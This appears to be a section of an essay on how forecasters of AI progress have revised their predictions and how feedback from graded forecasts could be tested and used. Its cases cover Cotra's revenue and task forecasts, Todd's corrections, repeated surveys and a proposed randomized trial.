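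Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of simulated futures passed this test, so the February date comes from the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run), mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues changed the forecast before they had found out why their model was wrong. They looked for the reason, but called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

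Zvi argues that many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were "fixing their failure to update previously". AI companies had been saying for months that their systems were speeding up research. Zvi notes that Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The group's previous forecasts dated from August, so its published dates didn't reflect that evidence until November.

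In April, though, the forecasters gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research soon, and explained why they didn't give more. Their caution was reasonable because most company leaders' predictions for 2025 had missed their deadlines. METR's team had also expected little acceleration, so its finding deserved more weight than Anthropic's own number.

The charge fits Lifland, who moved his forecast by about three years, better than Kokotajlo, who moved his by about one. The charge would be easier to judge if critics had published dated probabilities in August. Zvi now puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, so he and the group no longer disagree much.

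### Cotra's two sets of forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, registered forecasts for 2025 about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She later reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found they were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. She had predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $17 billion in annualised revenue, but they reached $30.5 billion.

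She first thought she had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which was about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting value, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected, which implies she expected revenue to grow 3.8-fold. The same growth from the better starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion. More than half of her error came from the starting value, so a lesson like "expect much faster growth" would have been too strong.

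In January 2026 she forecast $110 billion for December 2026, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as a rise of about five times, her estimate of the true growth in 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would have given about $153 billion. She seems to have learned the right growth rate but made an arithmetic error when applying it. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably be too low again.

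She forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months. The old trend of doubling every seven months would have given 16 hours, and the new trend of doubling every four months would have given 39, so her forecast was between the two. By March she had concluded that her software forecasts were far too low, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) suggests.

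Cotra's forecasts were mostly too high on benchmarks one year and too low on software the next. She may have overcorrected, or she may have kept the same habits while progress sped up. Each explanation would call for a different change to her forecasting, but two years of forecasts aren't enough to tell which is right.

She also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier ones by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she assessed the forecasts as of 13 August with help from two AI models. AI had completed two of the easier tasks by finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably completed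 a third, making a simple visual novel, and seemed on track to make a four-minute film. It was unclear whether AI could organise the party.

Among the harder tasks, only the mathematics task was in dispute. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could write the papers. Cotra thought AI had met the prediction "in spirit", since she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

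Her final score could still look excellent. If AI does all five easier tasks by December, the mathematics paper counts, and the other four harder tasks remain undone, her average Brier score will be 0.10, which is better than the 0.16 she should expect if her probabilities were exactly right. Yes/no scoring can therefore hide an error about the speed of progress when the thresholds are far enough apart.

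Planned Obsolescence gives a good reason for not raising its probabilities of more extreme events in proportion. It had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Its January forecasts included a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a birthday party planned by AI in August is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

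### Todd's corrections

Benjamin Todd says he made two mistakes in his forecasts from early 2025 and had corrected both by the end of that year. He had hedged between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and had thought about benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios.

The second correction works only at the low end of a scale. A benchmark score that doubled from 2.5% to 5% might reach 10% next year, but a score of 60% can't double. Working with odds, the ratio of successes to failures, avoids this problem. Going from 2.5% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 2.05, and the same factor takes a score of 60% to about 75%.

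Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he made these changes, and his numbers provide some evidence for this. His FrontierMath forecast was far too low, but his later forecast for METR's 80% horizon still looked on track in October.

But the two forecasts concern different measures. If he made the second in the spring 2026 round of the expert panel, he was also forecasting only about eight months ahead, and he knew that the faster trend had lasted another year. His revenue forecast may turn out too high. His account of his mistakes deserves some weight because he knows his own reasoning better than anyone. But he named those mistakes after seeing which forecasts had failed.

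### Surveys that ask again

Repeated surveys could provide better evidence because many people answer the same questions. The AI Digest survey ran again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and closed on 25 January. AI Futures Project pointed readers to the 2025 results when it invited them to take part, and Epoch AI included the same invitation in its analysis of those results. Respondents could therefore see where the 2025 group had gone wrong before they answered.

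The 2026 outcomes aren't in yet. When they are, the organisers could compare people who answered in both years with newcomers, but people who return may be more interested in AI or happier with their first score, and newcomers could read the same results. It may be more useful to compare returning people whose revenue forecasts had been far too low with the other returning people. If feedback works, the first group should have raised its growth estimates more, and its accuracy should have improved by more than luck would explain.

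Individual results can also mislead returning forecasters. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th of 413 in 2025. He did worst, relative to others, on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress. He might respond by lowering his coding forecasts, but the benchmark's faulty tests may have caused part of his error.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has shown little sign of improvement over its monthly rounds so far. In 2025 the panel underestimated AI performance on FrontierMath, and at the end of that year it underestimated performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. In spring 2026 its forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon again looked too low. But the questions differed between rounds, the panellists had few resolved questions to learn from, and all three errors could come from one mistake about the speed of progress.

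An older comparison shows how misleading average scores from two rounds can be. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) gives average log scores for two sets of AI forecasts on Metaculus, on questions with numerical answers. The earlier set, from late 2019 and early 2020, scored 1.766, and the later set scored 0.701. Higher scores are better, so accuracy seems to have fallen sharply.

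The earlier figure comes from only 11 questions and from a selected group of top forecasters and AI safety experts. The score also measures improvement over spreading probability evenly across a question's range. If a question allows answers from 0 to 1,000 and everybody knows that the answer is below 100, a forecaster who uses only that knowledge beats the standard by a factor of ten. Prieto found that the later group had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, which an average score can't show.

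### Better forecaster or easier year?

A forecaster's errors can shrink for reasons other than learning. People often review their methods after an unusually bad year, and the next year will usually be closer to normal whether or not they change anything. New results can also lead forecasters to correct a forecast before it is graded. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to score 52% on the MATH benchmark by June 2025. A year later AI had already reached 50.3%, so anybody would have raised that forecast, even without ever having seen a grade.

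Comparing the forecaster with a fixed rule in both years removes some of these effects. In this invented example, the rule predicts that each year's gain will equal the previous year's. The gain in the year before the first forecast was 10 points.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40% | 65% |
| Rule's forecast | 50% | 90% |
| Person's forecast | 55% | 80% |
| Outcome | 65% | 84% |
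| Rule's error | 15 points | 6 points |
| Person's error | 10 points | 4 points |

The person's error fell by 60% because the second year was easier to predict. The rule can't learn, and its error also fell by 60%. The person's skill score therefore stayed at 1/3, so the drop in error isn't evidence of learning.

Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 only partly pass this kind of test. His average error was 3.9 points, compared with 9.1 for the full-speed trend. He did far better than the trend on MATH and slightly worse on MMLU. If the rule includes the slowdowns he assumed, it gives 71% on MATH and 85% on MMLU, each off by only 1.4 points, so he would have done better without his other adjustments. But he chose the size of those slowdowns himself, so this version of the rule includes some of his skill. Since he gave no numbers in 2021, nobody can calculate how much his skill changed.

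A better baseline would use a formula to set the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found that record times in video games improve in a regular pattern that depends on the number of previous records. A model using this pattern predicted new records significantly better than a model that assumed no improvement. Epoch AI also adapted it to machine-learning benchmarks, which have less data.

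When the trend changes, one baseline isn't enough to grade a forecast. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert's forecast for METR's 80% horizon was close to the older trend of doubling every seven months. Doubling every four months would take the horizon to about 6 hours by the end of the year, which was Todd's forecast. Each had in effect picked one of the two trends. If the horizon is close to 6 hours at the end of the year, Todd deserves credit for picking the right trend, but one correct choice doesn't show that he can tell when a trend will end. Reporting both baselines next to each forecast would show which trend the forecaster had picked.

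### A routine for learning from grades

These cases suggest a routine that a forecaster or small team could follow every few months. Ben's FixBench forecast, which was 74% when the actual score was 81%, can illustrate it.

When Ben registers a forecast, he should record a median, an 80% interval, the version of the test, and what a simple trend would predict. He should also quantify his reasons, as Steinhardt did, perhaps attributing 15 points to better models and 7 to better tools. Checking the best score that day would guard against starting from an outdated one. If his forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, he should define what would count as one.

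After the deadline, somebody other than Ben should record the outcome under the original criteria, before seeing how it affects Ben's score. Ben then scores his forecast and the baseline in the same way. Since his forecast was the same as the baseline trend, his skill score on this question is zero. He learns more from that score than from his 7-point error, because it shows that he added nothing to a rule anyone could apply.

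Next he looks for the cause. The starting value might have been wrong, progress might have been faster than he assumed, or the test might have changed. Each cause needs a different correction. If better models added 22 points and tools added 7, his error was about the models, and raising all his forecasts for tools would make them worse. The cause also matters in Cotra's revenue forecast, where correcting the starting value would have removed over half of the error without any change to her views on growth.

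The revision should usually be smaller than the error. Suppose forecasters' lasting biases have a standard deviation of τ, and luck moves the result of a single question by σ. After the equivalent of n independent questions, the best share of the average error to correct is

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n).

With a τ of 5 points, a σ of 12 points and the equivalent of 2.3 independent questions, the share is about 0.29. A forecaster who was 10 points too low on average should therefore raise the next set of forecasts by only about 3 points. These numbers are invented, but with so few independent questions a year, any plausible values give a modest correction. An error with a known cause, such as a wrong starting figure, should instead be fixed in full.

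Ben should write down the new rule and date it. Otherwise he may think he corrected a mistake earlier than he did, or forget why he changed his mind and reverse the change after the next surprise.

### A trial that could isolate feedback

To find out whether feedback improves AI forecasts, researchers would have to assign it at random. Forecasters who follow AI news would learn the outcomes anyway, so the trial would test what a personal grade adds to knowing what happened.

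All participants would first answer the same questions. At the start of the next round, everyone would get the same summary of recent results and current scores. One randomly chosen group would get nothing else. A second would also see its own scores, its interval coverage and whether it had been too high or too low on each subject. A third would get the same report and spend an hour finding the causes of its errors. To separate the benefit of the report from that of extra time, the first two groups should also spend an hour on the new questions.

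The researchers would then compare the groups' next forecasts on identical questions, adjusting for each person's first-round score. Easier questions, a faster trend and regression to the mean would affect all three groups alike. The analysis should include people who drop out, for example by continuing to score their last forecast, because those with discouraging grades may be the most likely to leave.

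Even with more participants, a trial would need several rounds, with questions on a wide range of subjects. If the first round finds that most participants' forecasts were too low, the groups that receive feedback will raise theirs. They will then score better than the other groups if progress is fast and worse if it is slow, whether or not they have become better at judging evidence. Researchers running a one-year trial could therefore mistake a lucky adjustment for skill.

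Researchers could learn more from each round by also varying which subjects each person gets feedback on. One person could get a report on revenue and hiring, and another a report on benchmarks and laws. If people improved mainly on the subjects in their reports, they probably learned something specific to those subjects. If they improved equally on all four, the report may have taught them a general habit, such as giving wider intervals, or made them take the next round more seriously.

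The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would be a good place to test whether feedback improves forecasts, since it already surveys the same people every month. Its organisers would have to add more questions that resolve within a year and withhold personal scores from some members until the trial ended.
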